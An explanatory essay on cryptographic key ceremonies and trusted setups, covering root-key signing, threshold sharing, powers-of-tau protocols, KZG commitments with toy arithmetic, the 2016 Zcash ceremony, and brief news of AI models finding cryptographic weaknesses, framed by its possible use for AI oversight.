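# Key ceremonies and trusted setups as sources of public legitimacy, and what they could do for AI oversight

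## What key ceremonies and trusted setups are

A key ceremony is a scripted, recorded and usually witnessed event at which people generate, use, move or destroy a cryptographic key, a secret number on which the security of a larger system depends. The companies that vouch for the identity of websites hold key ceremonies, as do ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, and many cryptocurrency projects. The cryptocurrency ceremonies are often trusted setups, which are one-time procedures that produce a set of published numbers for everyone to use and must leave nobody knowing the secret behind those numbers. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, counts more than 40 trusted setups, the earliest perhaps a 2016 ceremony for the digital currency Zcash.

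Few of the people who depend on these systems can follow the mathematics, so the organisers film the proceedings, publish the records and look for participants in different countries who have no stake in common. Wang and colleagues describe such measures as a way of building social trust beyond what the mathematics can prove. AI oversight would also depend on evidence that few people could follow if regulators came to rely on cryptographic proofs, or on signed reports from computer chips, about which AI models are running and how.

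### The cryptography in outline

Much of modern cryptography works with pairs of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse links the two. In a simplified example, the owner raises 5 to a secret power and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. If the secret power is 6, the remainder is 8. Anyone could recover the 6 by trying every possible power, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method could find the secret on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

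A digital signature is a number that the owner of a private key calculates from the key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The check cannot show who used the key, so a thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's. This is why a private key that many people rely on is kept in a safe. Owners can also use their keys to sign other keys, forming a chain that starts with a root key. A certificate authority, for instance, is a company that signs statements ("certificates") that a given public key belongs to a given website. A browser that accepts the company's root key will accept every certificate that descends from it.

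A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash, so people can compare hashes instead of whole files. Duane Wessels, a fellow at the internet company Verisign, gives an example in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. Before ICANN signs a file from Verisign with the root key of the name system, a Verisign representative reads out the file's hash as a string of ordinary words, such as "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur", and the others in the room compare them with the words on a screen. They need no mathematics to do this, but they do need some trust in the computer behind the screen, since a corrupted machine could display the hash of one file and sign another.

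To make such corruption harder, organisers use an air-gapped computer, which has no network connection and receives data only from a disc or memory stick that somebody carries to it. They keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs files with it without revealing it. This equipment is no longer unusual. *Certificate authority ceremonies*, a record kept by the astronomy project CCAT, describes an event in April 2026 that used an air-gapped laptop, an HSM and a safe to set up certificates for the project's own computers. However, people in the room cannot see what happens inside an HSM, so they rely on the manufacturer and on the laboratories that certify such devices.

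A key held by one person is easy to steal and easy to lose. A threshold rule, written m-of-n, lets any m of n key holders act together, while fewer than m can do nothing. For example, a 2-of-3 rule can hide the secret 7 in the line y = 7 + 3x by giving three people one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7 at x = 0, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders, so that one share gives no hint of the secret, and use curves instead of lines for higher thresholds. VeriSign (1997), then a young certificate authority, set a 5-of-9 rule in its practice statement for signing with its top-level keys. Four corrupt holders could not sign on their own under this rule, and the remaining five could still sign if four were missing.

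The last tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces whoever checks it that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Someone who pays in Zcash can prove that the coins exist and are hers to spend without showing the amount or the recipient. Many such proof systems need public parameters, which are published numbers that everyone uses to make and check proofs. A trusted setup produces these parameters from a secret called the trapdoor. Anyone who holds the trapdoor can make proofs of false statements that pass every check. In a private currency, that person could create coins from nothing.

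### Secrets to keep and secrets to destroy

The owners of a root key generate it once and guard it for years because they will want to sign with it again. For the internet's name system, they do so every three months. In a trusted setup, by contrast, the secret is no longer needed once the public parameters exist, and from then on it is only a danger. Wang and colleagues leave the name-system ceremonies out of their survey because those signing events must recur.

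Suppose the trapdoor in the toy arithmetic above is again 6. The setup publishes the results for 6, 6² and 6³, which are 8, 13 and 6, the remainders when 5⁶, 5³⁶ and 5²¹⁶ are divided by 23. People who make proofs calculate with this list and never need the trapdoor. Real lists are far longer, and in some ceremonies each participant had to process tens of gigabytes. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains in *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) that the secret must exist at some point to give the numbers their mathematical structure, and that everyone must then forget it.

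Some proof systems need no such secret, and cryptographers call their setups transparent. Wang and colleagues consider them clearly more secure. Projects still use trusted setups because the proofs are shorter and take less computation to check, and a project has to hold the ceremony only once.

A witness should look for different things depending on what happens to the secret. At a root key ceremony, a witness can see most of what is worth checking: that the device from the safe is the one named in the script, its seal is intact, enough key holders are present, the file has the right hash, and the device goes back behind a locked door at the end. These checks don't rule out an earlier leak or a flaw inside the HSM, but if one fails, the people in the room can see it.

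A trusted setup succeeds only if something is absent, namely any surviving copy of the secret, and no camera can film that. A participant may burn a laptop on video, and the video would look the same if a copy had left the building an hour before. Nor does mathematics fill the gap. A participant can prove that a contribution has the correct form, but Wang and colleagues point out that such a proof cannot show that its maker has kept no copy, and that there is in general no cryptographic proof of deletion, because anyone can copy digital data. (They mention theoretical exceptions that use quantum computers.)

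Designers therefore spread the secret over many people. Each participant in turn mixes their own random number into the parameters and then destroys it. The full trapdoor is the product of all those numbers. Buterin's post gives more than 100 participants as normal. This is an n-of-n rule, so one missing share makes the secret unrecoverable. A trusted setup aims for that outcome, which would be a disaster for the owner of a root key. If the ceremony is open, a person who distrusts every other participant can contribute a number and destroy it, and then needs to trust only their own conduct, computer and software.

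### Where the word "ceremony" comes from

Certificate authorities adopted key ceremonies early. VeriSign's 1997 rules divided each key into shares, and a holder could accept a share only after a majority of the share holders had personally watched it being made and handed out. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), which certificate authorities and browser makers draw up together, is the industry's common rulebook today. Its clause on *CA Key Pair Generation* requires an authority that creates a root key to follow a written script, to film the entire process or have a qualified auditor watch it, and to obtain the auditor's opinion that it "followed its key ceremony". The ceremony is intended for the auditor, and the clause gives the public no right to attend.

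PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, relies on a "web of trust" in which users vouch for one another's public keys without any authority. They do much of this at key-signing parties. In one common method, a coordinator collects everyone's public keys beforehand and sends out a single list. At the party, the coordinator reads out the hash of the list, and each participant confirms that their own entry is correct. The participants then stand in a line that folds back on itself, so that everyone passes everyone else and shows two identity documents. Afterwards, each participant signs the keys that passed both checks. Participants generally keep computers out of the room because they would make cheating easier. The checks establish only that a key belongs to the person with a certain passport, not that the person is honest or careful. But participants see for themselves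 the evidence on which they sign, which is true of almost no other event described here.

The word "ceremony" also has a theoretical sense. The technology journalist Jon Udell described it in a column (Udell 2005) about a design document by Carl Ellison, a security researcher at Intel. Ellison credited his colleague Jesse Walker with the term. Engineers normally analyse a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages between computers, and leave out the people using them. Ellison objected that people are part of the system even though they "don't have network interfaces". The abstract of his later paper, reproduced in *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007) on the security blog Shostack + Friends, extends the protocol to a "ceremony" that includes people as nodes alongside computers. Speech, screens and the handing over of physical objects count as links between the nodes.

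The change of scope matters because many attacks exploit the people involved. If a customer types a bank password into a fake website over a perfectly encrypted connection, the ceremony has failed even though the protocol worked. By the same standard, a key ceremony is badly designed if it depends on tired witnesses listening closely to 32 words in a row, however good its cryptography. Later researchers turned the idea into a formal method. *X Men*, a study that treats human participants as part of the model, applied its analysis to two real cases and found concrete vulnerabilities in both.

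Ellison's sense of "ceremony" is much wider than "key ceremony", since it includes logging in to a bank, and it has little to do with ritual. Udell remarked that only a security specialist would see any likeness between Ellison's ceremonies and a wedding. The key ceremonies later held in public are more like weddings than Ellison's examples were. Wessels, in the CircleID article, plays down the speeches and formal dress, but says one of the two main reasons for the name-system events is to bring people together to witness the process. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for trusted setups. The protocol is the mathematical specification, with a security proof, and the ceremony is the actual event, including its software, chosen participants and public, and is meant partly to convince people. They add that researchers have formalised the protocols thoroughly, while practitioners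 have improvised many details of the ceremonies.

### Acceptance and good reasons for it

The word "legitimacy" can refer to whether a ceremony convinces people or to whether it should. An institution has descriptive legitimacy when people in fact accept its authority. It has normative legitimacy when it deserves acceptance by some stated standard, such as fairness, competence or the consent of those it governs. An institution can have one without the other, since the public may reject a well-run vote count or accept a rigged one. A survey can measure descriptive legitimacy, but establishing normative legitimacy takes an argument about the standard and evidence that the institution meets it.

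When ICANN generated the first root key for the domain name system, volunteers from more than ten countries travelled to a small town in Virginia to witness the ceremony and take part (ICANN, 2010). Olaf Kolkman, writing for the Internet Society in 2016, held that the ceremony provides the transparency the internet community needs to trust the system's data. But the Internet Society's *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017) describes a ceremony that used newly changed software, and the writer, who clearly knew the technology, stated that he had not audited or reviewed the code or the changes. Even someone who understood the system well therefore trusted part of it without checking, and a lay viewer of the video has to trust much more.

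One way to tell good reasons from mere reassurance is to ask whether the event would have looked different if something had gone wrong. If somebody had swapped the file on its way to the ceremony, a computer that had not been tampered with would have shown words that did not match the ones read aloud. A match is therefore evidence, even for a listener who doesn't know what a hash is. Burning the laptop fails this test because it would have looked the same either way. Lay people may also reason indirectly that critical experts were free to attend and check the records, and that none of them objected. That reasoning is only as good as the experts' actual checking, which outsiders can seldom see. So it is an open question whether watching or joining such an event can give people who cannot check the cryptography a good reason to accept the result, or only the feeling that they have one.

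## What the one-honest-participant guarantee proves and assumes

A trusted setup is secure if at least one contributor picked a secret at random, kept it private and destroyed it. Cryptographers call this the one-honest-participant assumption and have proved theorems that make it precise. Such a theorem is a better reason to accept a setup than the look of the event. But the theorems depend on conditions, some of which concern software, human behaviour and mathematical conjectures.

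### Building the parameters in turns

Most trusted setups in practice produce a list of numbers called "powers of tau". The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for the trapdoor, and g for a public starting number. The list is

g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³), …, g^(τ^d)

and its length d limits how complicated a statement people can later prove with it. Contributors build the list in turns, and Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Lite-PoT*, set out the step that each of them performs. A contributor takes the current list, picks a random number r, and raises the first element to the power r, the second to r², and in general the i-th to r^i. The i-th element then becomes g^((τr)^i), so the new list has the same form as the old one, with τ·r in place of τ. The contributor publishes the new list and destroys r.

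As a toy example, let g be 2 and keep only remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 then cycle through 11 values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1), so only an exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters. The ceremony's list starts with τ = 1, so every element is 2, and three people contribute the secrets 3, 5 and 7.

| | First element | Second element | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
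| Start | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After the secret 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| After the secret 5 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| After the secret 7 | 18 | 8 | 6 |

The first contributor calculates 2³ = 8 for the first element and 2⁹ for the second, which leaves 6 after division by 23. The others do the same with their own secrets. The final trapdoor is 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which leaves 6 after division by 11. None of the three contributors needed to know the trapdoor, but someone who did could have written down the last row directly, since 2⁶ leaves 18 and 2³⁶ leaves 8 after division by 23.

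Suppose the people with the secrets 3 and 7 collude. Together they know that the trapdoor is 21r, or 10r after removing multiples of 11, where r is the secret of the person in the middle. As r runs from 1 to 10, 10r takes each value from 1 to 10 exactly once. So by pooling their secrets, they learn nothing about the trapdoor that they could not learn from the published lists. The same reasoning applies to a thousand colluders and one honest contributor.

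In the toy example, anyone can find the exponent from the published lists by trying all ten possibilities. Real setups use elliptic-curve groups with more than 2²⁵⁰ elements, which makes such a search infeasible.

### Checking that each contribution builds on the last

A dishonest contributor could ignore the list so far and start a new one. *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) gives an example with two people. Alice publishes her element, and Bob discards it and publishes one made from his secret alone. Bob's element looks like any other, but he knows the whole trapdoor. Contributors must therefore publish evidence that each new list builds on the previous one. The transcript, the public record of the setup, preserves both the lists and the evidence.

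The evidence has to show that the contributor knows the number r that turns the old first element into the new one. This stops Bob from replacing Alice's g^τ with a fresh g^s, because r would then be s/τ, which he can't calculate without knowing τ.

The contributor must also be able to prove that he knows r without revealing it. Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published a way to do this in 2017, in the protocol that most later setups copied, and *Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, explains it. A hash function turns the transcript so far and the contributor's g^r into a new group element R, which nobody can predict or control. The contributor then publishes R^r. Cryptographers assume that nobody can produce both g^r and R^r without knowing r.

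A checker who doesn't know r still needs to confirm that both elements contain the same one. The tool for this is a pairing, a function e that exists on certain elliptic curves and satisfies

e(g^a, h^b) = e(g, h)^(ab)

for any exponents a and b. A pairing makes it possible to multiply two hidden exponents, once, and compare the result with another such product. To check the proof of knowledge, one compares e(g, R^r) with e(g^r, R). Both equal e(g, R)^r if the contributor was truthful.

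Pairings also link the new list to the old one. If P is the old first element and P′ the new one, then e(P′, h) must equal e(P, h^r), where h is a public element of a second group and the contributor publishes h^r. Further pairings check that each element contains exactly one more factor of τ than the one before it, so e(Pᵢ₊₁, h) must equal e(Pᵢ, h^τ) for every neighbouring pair. Software combines these thousands of comparisons into one by giving each a random weight. Finally, it checks that r isn't zero, because a zero would turn every element into 1 and erase all earlier contributions.

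The toy group has no pairing, so a checker would have to find the exponents by trial. That is easy with 11 elements, which is another reason the toy protects nothing. In a real setup, the checks establish that each contributor knew an r and applied it correctly, but not that r was random or has been destroyed.

### What the trapdoor buys

How a forger could use the trapdoor is easiest to see in a Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) commitment, which many proof systems use. A commitment is a short number that fixes a body of data, so that the data's owner can later reveal one piece and prove that it belongs to the original. In the KZG scheme, the data are represented as a polynomial f, and the commitment is C = g^(f(τ)). The owner can calculate C by combining elements of the public list, without knowing τ.

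Suppose the owner wants to show that f has the value y at a point z. The proof is the element

π = g^((f(τ) − y)/(τ − z)).

If y is the true value, the polynomial f(x) − y is divisible by x − z. The quotient is another polynomial, so the owner can again calculate π from the public list. If y is false, the division leaves a remainder, and the owner can't calculate π from the list. The checker uses only published numbers to compare e(C·g^(−y), h) with e(π, h^(τ−z)).

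Someone who knows τ doesn't have to divide polynomials at all, because τ − z is simply a number. For any y, true or false, that person can calculate

π = (C·g^(−y))^(1/(τ − z))

and the check will succeed.

Suppose the polynomial is f(x) = x² + 2x + 1, with the toy parameters above. From the public elements 18 and 8, the owner calculates the commitment C = 8 × 18² × 2, which leaves 9 after division by 23. The true value at z = 2 is also 9, the quotient polynomial is x + 4, and the honest proof is 18 × 2⁴, which leaves 12. A forger who knows that τ is 6 can instead "prove" that the value is 3. The forger calculates C·g^(−3), which is 9 divided by 8, or 4, because 4 × 8 leaves 9. Since τ − z is 4, and 1/4 is 3 among the exponents (4 × 3 leaves 1 after division by 11), the forged proof is 4³, which leaves 18. In powers of 2, the commitment is 2⁵ and the forged proof is 2⁶. The check requires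 4 × 6 to equal 5 − 3 up to multiples of 11, and the forged proof passes because 24 leaves 2 after division by 11.

People without the trapdoor can't do this as long as the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, as cryptographers believe it does. The assumption is that nobody who has only the public list can feasibly find a number c and the element g^(1/(τ+c)). A forger could do so by dividing the forged proof by an honest proof for the same point. The unknown f(τ) cancels, leaving g^((y − y′)/(τ − z)), where y is the true value and y′ the false one. The forger knows both values, so they can raise this to the power 1/(y − y′) to get g^(1/(τ − z)), which the assumption rules out (here c = −z).

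### What the theorem covers

Kohlweiss and colleagues proved their version of the guarantee for Groth16, a widely used proof system with very short proofs. Its setup has two phases, one that makes general powers of tau and one that adapts them to a particular program. The attacker in the theorem may contribute many times, see every intermediate list and choose each contribution in response to the others. Even so, the attacker can't get a proof accepted without knowing a valid solution to the statement, provided the parameters pass all the checks and each phase includes at least one honest contribution.

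The proof of this theorem assumes that finding exponents is difficult. It also treats the hash function's outputs as perfectly random and assumes that attackers make new group elements only by combining ones they have already seen. Cryptographers often accept these last two idealisations, but real hash functions and attackers may not satisfy them.

The setup needs an honest participant to prevent people from proving false statements, but not to protect the privacy of those who make proofs. Bowe, Gabizon and Green (2017), in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*, offer a strong guarantee of zero knowledge even if every participant in the setup is malicious, and Kohlweiss and colleagues rely on a similar result for any parameters that pass the checks. A corrupt setup for a private currency could therefore let someone counterfeit coins, but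 it would not reveal who had paid whom.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro showing that zero-knowledge proofs of this type cannot stay fully reliable without an honest participant. If a malicious party makes the parameters, a system cannot guarantee both that false statements fail and that proofs of true ones reveal nothing. This is because cryptographers define zero knowledge in a way that lets them show a proof reveals nothing by showing that someone with the trapdoor could have produced it without knowing the hidden information, and anyone who can do that can also "prove" falsehoods.

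The last contributor can bias the result slightly by trying many values of r and keeping one that gives the result some chosen feature, such as a first bit of 0. To prevent this, the 2017 protocol finishes each phase with a random beacon, a public number that nobody could have known in advance, for example one calculated from a future Bitcoin block. Bitcoin miners can influence their blocks, however, so this beacon isn't perfect. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that a slight bias doesn't help a forger, so the beacon is unnecessary.

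Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon would keep a setup secure even if every participant were malicious, but it could not keep the trapdoor secret in that case. The beacon's number is public, so participants who pooled all their secrets could multiply it in to compute the trapdoor.

### How independent the participants are

The theorem assumes that at least one participant is honest but does not prove it. People usually argue that a large setup is bound to include one. Bottinelli makes this argument explicitly, saying that each additional contributor raises the probability that at least one behaved honestly and escaped attack. This is correct if the participants' failures are independent.

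An example with invented numbers shows how much the guarantee depends on secrets being compromised independently. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 probability of obtaining each participant's secret, independently of the others. With six participants, the probability of obtaining all six secrets is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Now add a 2% probability of a common-cause failure, a single fault that exposes every secret at once. The total risk for n participants is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3ⁿ.

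| Participants | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 2.1% |
| 20 | under 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

After about six participants, recruiting more hardly changes the total risk. Halving the chance of a common cause would reduce that risk more than adding another thousand people. The figures for independent thefts are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that every stolen secret reaches the same attacker. Thieves who didn't know of one another could not combine their secrets. A common cause is dangerous because it delivers all the secrets to one place.

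Shared software is the most obvious candidate. Bottinelli points out that a program's secret numbers can remain in memory after it has finished with them. Programmers add instructions to overwrite them, but some compilers, the tools that turn source code into a running program, have removed those instructions as useless. A contributor could then follow every rule and still fail to destroy r. Weak random numbers are worse, because an attacker who can guess them needs no access to anybody's machine, and the setup is worthless even if everyone behaved honestly. In the theorem, an "honest" participant must have had working software and hardware as well as good intentions.

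The remedies therefore depend on variety. Wang and colleagues recommend several independently written programs, outside audits, computers that have never been online and different physical sources of randomness. They also found that many projects had documented their procedure too poorly for anyone to write an independent program, so contributors had to run the organisers' code. Having participants from twenty countries is little evidence against a shared fault if all of them downloaded the same file.

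### Whether anyone checks and uses the parameters correctly

The guarantee applies only to parameters that pass the checks, and the checks take work. For a program with about two million multiplications, the designers of the 2017 protocol estimated that verifying a single contribution would take 55 minutes. They expected the coordinator to do it, along with anyone else who wished to. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) objects that this is not enough, and describes simple attacks that work unless either every user or every participant verifies the final parameters. Someone who accepts a file unchecked might receive one made outside the ceremony by a person who knows its trapdoor. The paper also offers a faster method that checks many elements together, which makes wider verification more practical.

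A participant who behaved honestly can find their own contribution in the transcript and check only what came after it. This is because, under the theorem of Kohlweiss and colleagues, the starting point of a chain of contributions doesn't matter as long as the chain contains an honest one. Everyone else has to check the whole chain or rely on somebody who has.

A system can be faulty even if its parameters are correct. Kohlweiss and colleagues recall that a small error in the paper behind Zcash's first proof system would have let an attacker create unlimited money unnoticed, and honest contributors could not have prevented it. The program that people make proofs about may also be wrong. If a programmer forgets to require that the sender of a payment owns the coins, even a sound proof system will prove only that the sender satisfied the remaining rules. Groth16 also needs a new second phase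 whenever the program changes, so last year's setup gives no assurance about a program that has changed since.

### How the protocols developed

Researchers have mostly worked on making it easier to take part. In *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2015), Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues presented a protocol for this family of proof systems that stays secure as long as one party is honest. For the design behind Zcash, each party needed about four hours of computing, spread over several rounds. The protocol came with a program for checking the broadcast messages, because it was meant to convince users who would take no part in it.

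Zcash held its first ceremony in 2016 with a protocol of this older type. Every participant had to commit to a secret at the start, then remain available and guard their equipment until the end. If one dropped out, the procedure stopped. *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, from Electric Coin Co., the company that developed Zcash, explains that this kept the number of participants to a handful. Under the 2017 protocol, people join, contribute and leave. Different projects can also share the first phase, which takes more work than the second. Because participants no longer had to stay throughout, ceremonies could grow, and Ethereum's 2023 ceremony gathered more than 140,000 contributions.

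In 2018, Groth, Kohlweiss, Maller and others introduced proof systems with updatable parameters. Anyone can contribute to the parameters, even after the system is in use, and one honest update is enough to make them secure. A sceptic who missed the original ceremony can therefore still contribute, but the contribution protects nobody until other users adopt the new parameters. Updatable systems are less efficient than Groth16. In 2021, Kohlweiss and colleagues strengthened the security case for the Groth16 setup by analysing its proof of knowledge more strictly and removing the need for the beacon.

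In practice, all of these designs have a coordinator who receives the contributions and puts them in order. The coordinator can't learn the trapdoor from this role, but could turn people away, and an attacker who wanted to stop the ceremony would know whom to target. In *Powers-of-Tau to the People*, Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues (2022) replaced the coordinator with a program on the Ethereum blockchain that accepts a valid contribution from anyone who pays the transaction fee. Ng and colleagues cite a high fee of $315 for one contribution to a list of 1,024 elements, which is too short for many purposes.

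Ng and colleagues' own protocol cuts the cost about sixteenfold, making lists of up to 32,768 elements feasible. The blockchain program immediately checks that the contributor knows r, and it provisionally accepts the form of the list. Anyone who finds an error can then submit a short proof of it, and the program returns to the last valid list. The protocol therefore also depends on at least one competent person examining each new list. Wang and colleagues found no ceremony that worked without a central coordinator and also met their other standards of openness and record-keeping.

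### Proof systems that need no secret

Transparent systems, in which nobody ever handles a trapdoor, may need only a few group elements with no known relation to one another, and a hash function can produce these from a public phrase. Some exponent connects any two of them, but nobody has calculated it, and finding it would mean solving the same hard problem that any other attacker faces. Powers of tau can't be generated this way, because their elements must have an exact relation to one another, and no known method creates that relation without somebody using a secret.

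Wang and colleagues compare the costs of many commitment schemes, five of which appear below. The entries show how costs grow with d, the size of the committed data, ignoring constant factors.

| Scheme | Secret setup | Size of a proof | Work to make a proof | Work to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | Yes | 1 group element | d | Constant |
| Bulletproofs | No | 2 log d group elements | d | d |
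| Dory | No | 6 log d group elements | √d | log d |
| FRI | No | Grows with (log d)² | d | Grows with (log d)² |
| Behemoth | No | 66 elements and numbers in all | d³/log d | Constant |

For about a million data points, a KZG proof is one group element, a Bulletproofs proof is about 40 and a Dory proof is about 120. The work of checking a Bulletproofs proof also grows in proportion to the data, which is a serious drawback on a blockchain, where thousands of computers may each repeat the check. Behemoth's proofs are constant in size and quick to check, but doubling the data multiplies the work of producing one by roughly eight. Nobody has yet found a scheme that needs no secret setup and has constant proof size, constant checking time and proving work that grows only in proportion to the data.

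Designers must weigh these drawbacks against the trouble of organising a ceremony. Wong (2022) reports in *ZK FAQ* that practitioners generally consider ceremonies "a pain to run". A system that produces few proofs, or whose users can tolerate slower checks, has little reason to accept a trapdoor. A busy blockchain has more reason to accept one, because a few hundred extra bytes in every transaction soon add up.

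### If the mathematics fails

Honest participants do not protect against someone who can calculate τ from the public list, no matter how many people contributed or how thoroughly they destroyed their machines. The list contains both g and g^τ, so anyone able to find exponents in the group could recover the trapdoor, even years after the ceremony, without stealing anything.

A large enough quantum computer could recover the secret exponent from a setup's public parameters. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that recovers such exponents efficiently, on elliptic curves as well as in simpler groups. Nobody is publicly known to have built a machine big enough to use it against real keys, but setup parameters remain public, so a future machine could attack those made today. Proofs already checked and recorded before such an attack became possible would keep their value,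 but any that first appeared afterwards would be worthless as evidence.

Avoiding a secret setup doesn't by itself protect a system from quantum computers. Bulletproofs and Dory have no trapdoor to leak, but they depend on the same kind of hard problem as KZG. FRI relies on hash functions, against which the known quantum attacks are much weaker. The wider internet is also moving to cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a "historic transition" from two older methods, elliptic curves and RSA, to post-quantum algorithms.

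AI systems have become a second source of new attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks that researchers found with one of the company's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that outsiders can easily verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the researchers' code and checking whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. Subtler improvements need a computer-checked proof, and an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

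On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

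Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected. Official warnings had also differed in tone. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote of "a significant threat", but a notice it issued that day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets.

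Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the discoveries matter for any trusted setup. If an assumption behind a setup were false, it would also have been false on the day of the ceremony, and no witness or participant could have noticed. The public also can't test the new findings as it could test the attack on HAWK, because there is no code to run or proof to read.

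## The Zcash ceremonies and the flaw they could not prevent

Zcash, a digital currency that hides who paid whom and how much, launched on 28 October 2016. Six people had carried out its first trusted setup the weekend before. Anyone who held the setup's trapdoor, which the developers called "toxic waste", could have counterfeited coins unnoticed because the amounts were hidden, so users needed a reason to believe that no one held it. No evidence has emerged that anyone stole or kept it. But Zcash was open to unlimited counterfeiting for its first two years because the setup that the six had faithfully carried out contained a mathematical mistake.

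Early in 2016, Greg Slepak of okTurtles, a non-profit that promotes decentralised technology, published a list of questions about the plan. He asked how many people would take part, whether they would all belong to the same clique, whether there would be cameras or a live broadcast, and whether the company would wait for an independent audit. He also recognised that a delay would give attackers time to prepare, while a rushed setup might contain a serious flaw that nobody had noticed.

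### Six Witnesses and three false names

Zooko Wilcox, the company's chief executive, called the participants "Witnesses". His account, Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, explains that he picked five people he trusted to be ethical and to protect their computers well, and served as the sixth himself. Andrew Miller, a computer scientist who advised Zcash, and Peter Van Valkenburgh of the research group Coin Center took part under their own names. Wilcox invented names for the other three, so that an attacker who had eavesdropped on one Witness would not know whom else to target.

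"Moses Spears" was Derek Hinch of NCC Group, a security firm that the company had secretly hired. "Fabrice Renault" was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been openly sceptical of the setup. Wilcox told him that taking part would put him in the best position to criticise it, and paid his expenses but no fee. *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man* (Locke, 2022) reported that Snowden, who had exposed secret US surveillance programmes in 2013, said in a video in April 2022 that he was the third pseudonymous participant, "John Dobbertin". He had agreed to help because academic cryptographers he trusted were working on Zcash, and because only one participant had to remain uncompromised.

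Slepak might have found Snowden's name reassuring, since he feared attacks by intelligence agencies most, but those agencies also had more reason to watch Snowden than to watch any other Witness. The news was of little use by 2022, because Zcash had replaced the 2016 parameters more than three years earlier. Everyone who relied on those parameters had accepted an unnamed participant on Wilcox's word.

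### Two computers and a stack of discs

Each Witness used two computers. The first, the "compute node", was new, and the Witness removed its wireless hardware before first switching it on. It generated the Witness's share of the trapdoor and never connected to a network. The second was online and exchanged messages with a server run by Sean Bowe, one of the software's engineers. The Witness carried data between the two on DVDs.

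According to a copy of the company's own record on the website Bitzec, each compute node first displayed a hash that committed its owner to a particular share, and the owner copied the hash by hand to the other machine. The six participants then took turns in three rounds. Each person needed about an hour for the first round, two hours for the second and 40 minutes for the third. The whole procedure lasted about 27 hours. It would have stopped if anyone had dropped out, so the organisers had held three rehearsals. DVD drives failed in two of them, and the engineers changed the software so that people could recover from such faults.

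The discs also served as evidence. Because they were write-once, an intruder who took over a compute node could not have erased the messages used to break in. If somebody later discovered a flaw in a DVD drive, investigators could search the discs for data that exploited it. The company linked all the messages in a chain of hashes, posted the chain on Twitter and the Internet Archive, and recorded it in the Bitcoin blockchain, which made later tampering easy to detect. A successful attack through the DVD drive would have left traces, but someone could have stolen a share by other means, such as a hidden camera or radio signals, without leaving any.

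The instructions required the Witnesses only to turn off their compute nodes at the end, which wiped their shares from memory. Wilcox's team also smashed the memory chips and burned them in a fire pit. Todd, who had driven across British Columbia with his compute node in a foil-lined box, put on a gas mask and burned the machine with a propane torch while a camera recorded him.

### What an invited witness could see

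Wilcox also invited a journalist, Morgen Peck, to watch him at work in a hotel in Boulder, Colorado. Her IEEE Spectrum article, *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, is unusually clear about what a witness can vouch for. She could confirm that the computer was new, that its wireless card and hard drive had been removed, that no intruder entered while she watched, and that the memory chips burned. She could not audit the software, because she lacked the training and the company had not yet released the code.

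The company kept almost everything secret until the ceremony was over, including the date, the participants and the software. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, told Peck that only the shares should have needed secrecy, and that "something's wrong" if the organisers thought otherwise. Secrecy made it harder for attackers to prepare, but it also meant that only a few people inside the company had examined the software. Wilcox replied that secrecy was not the main defence, because an attacker would still have to break into six stations.

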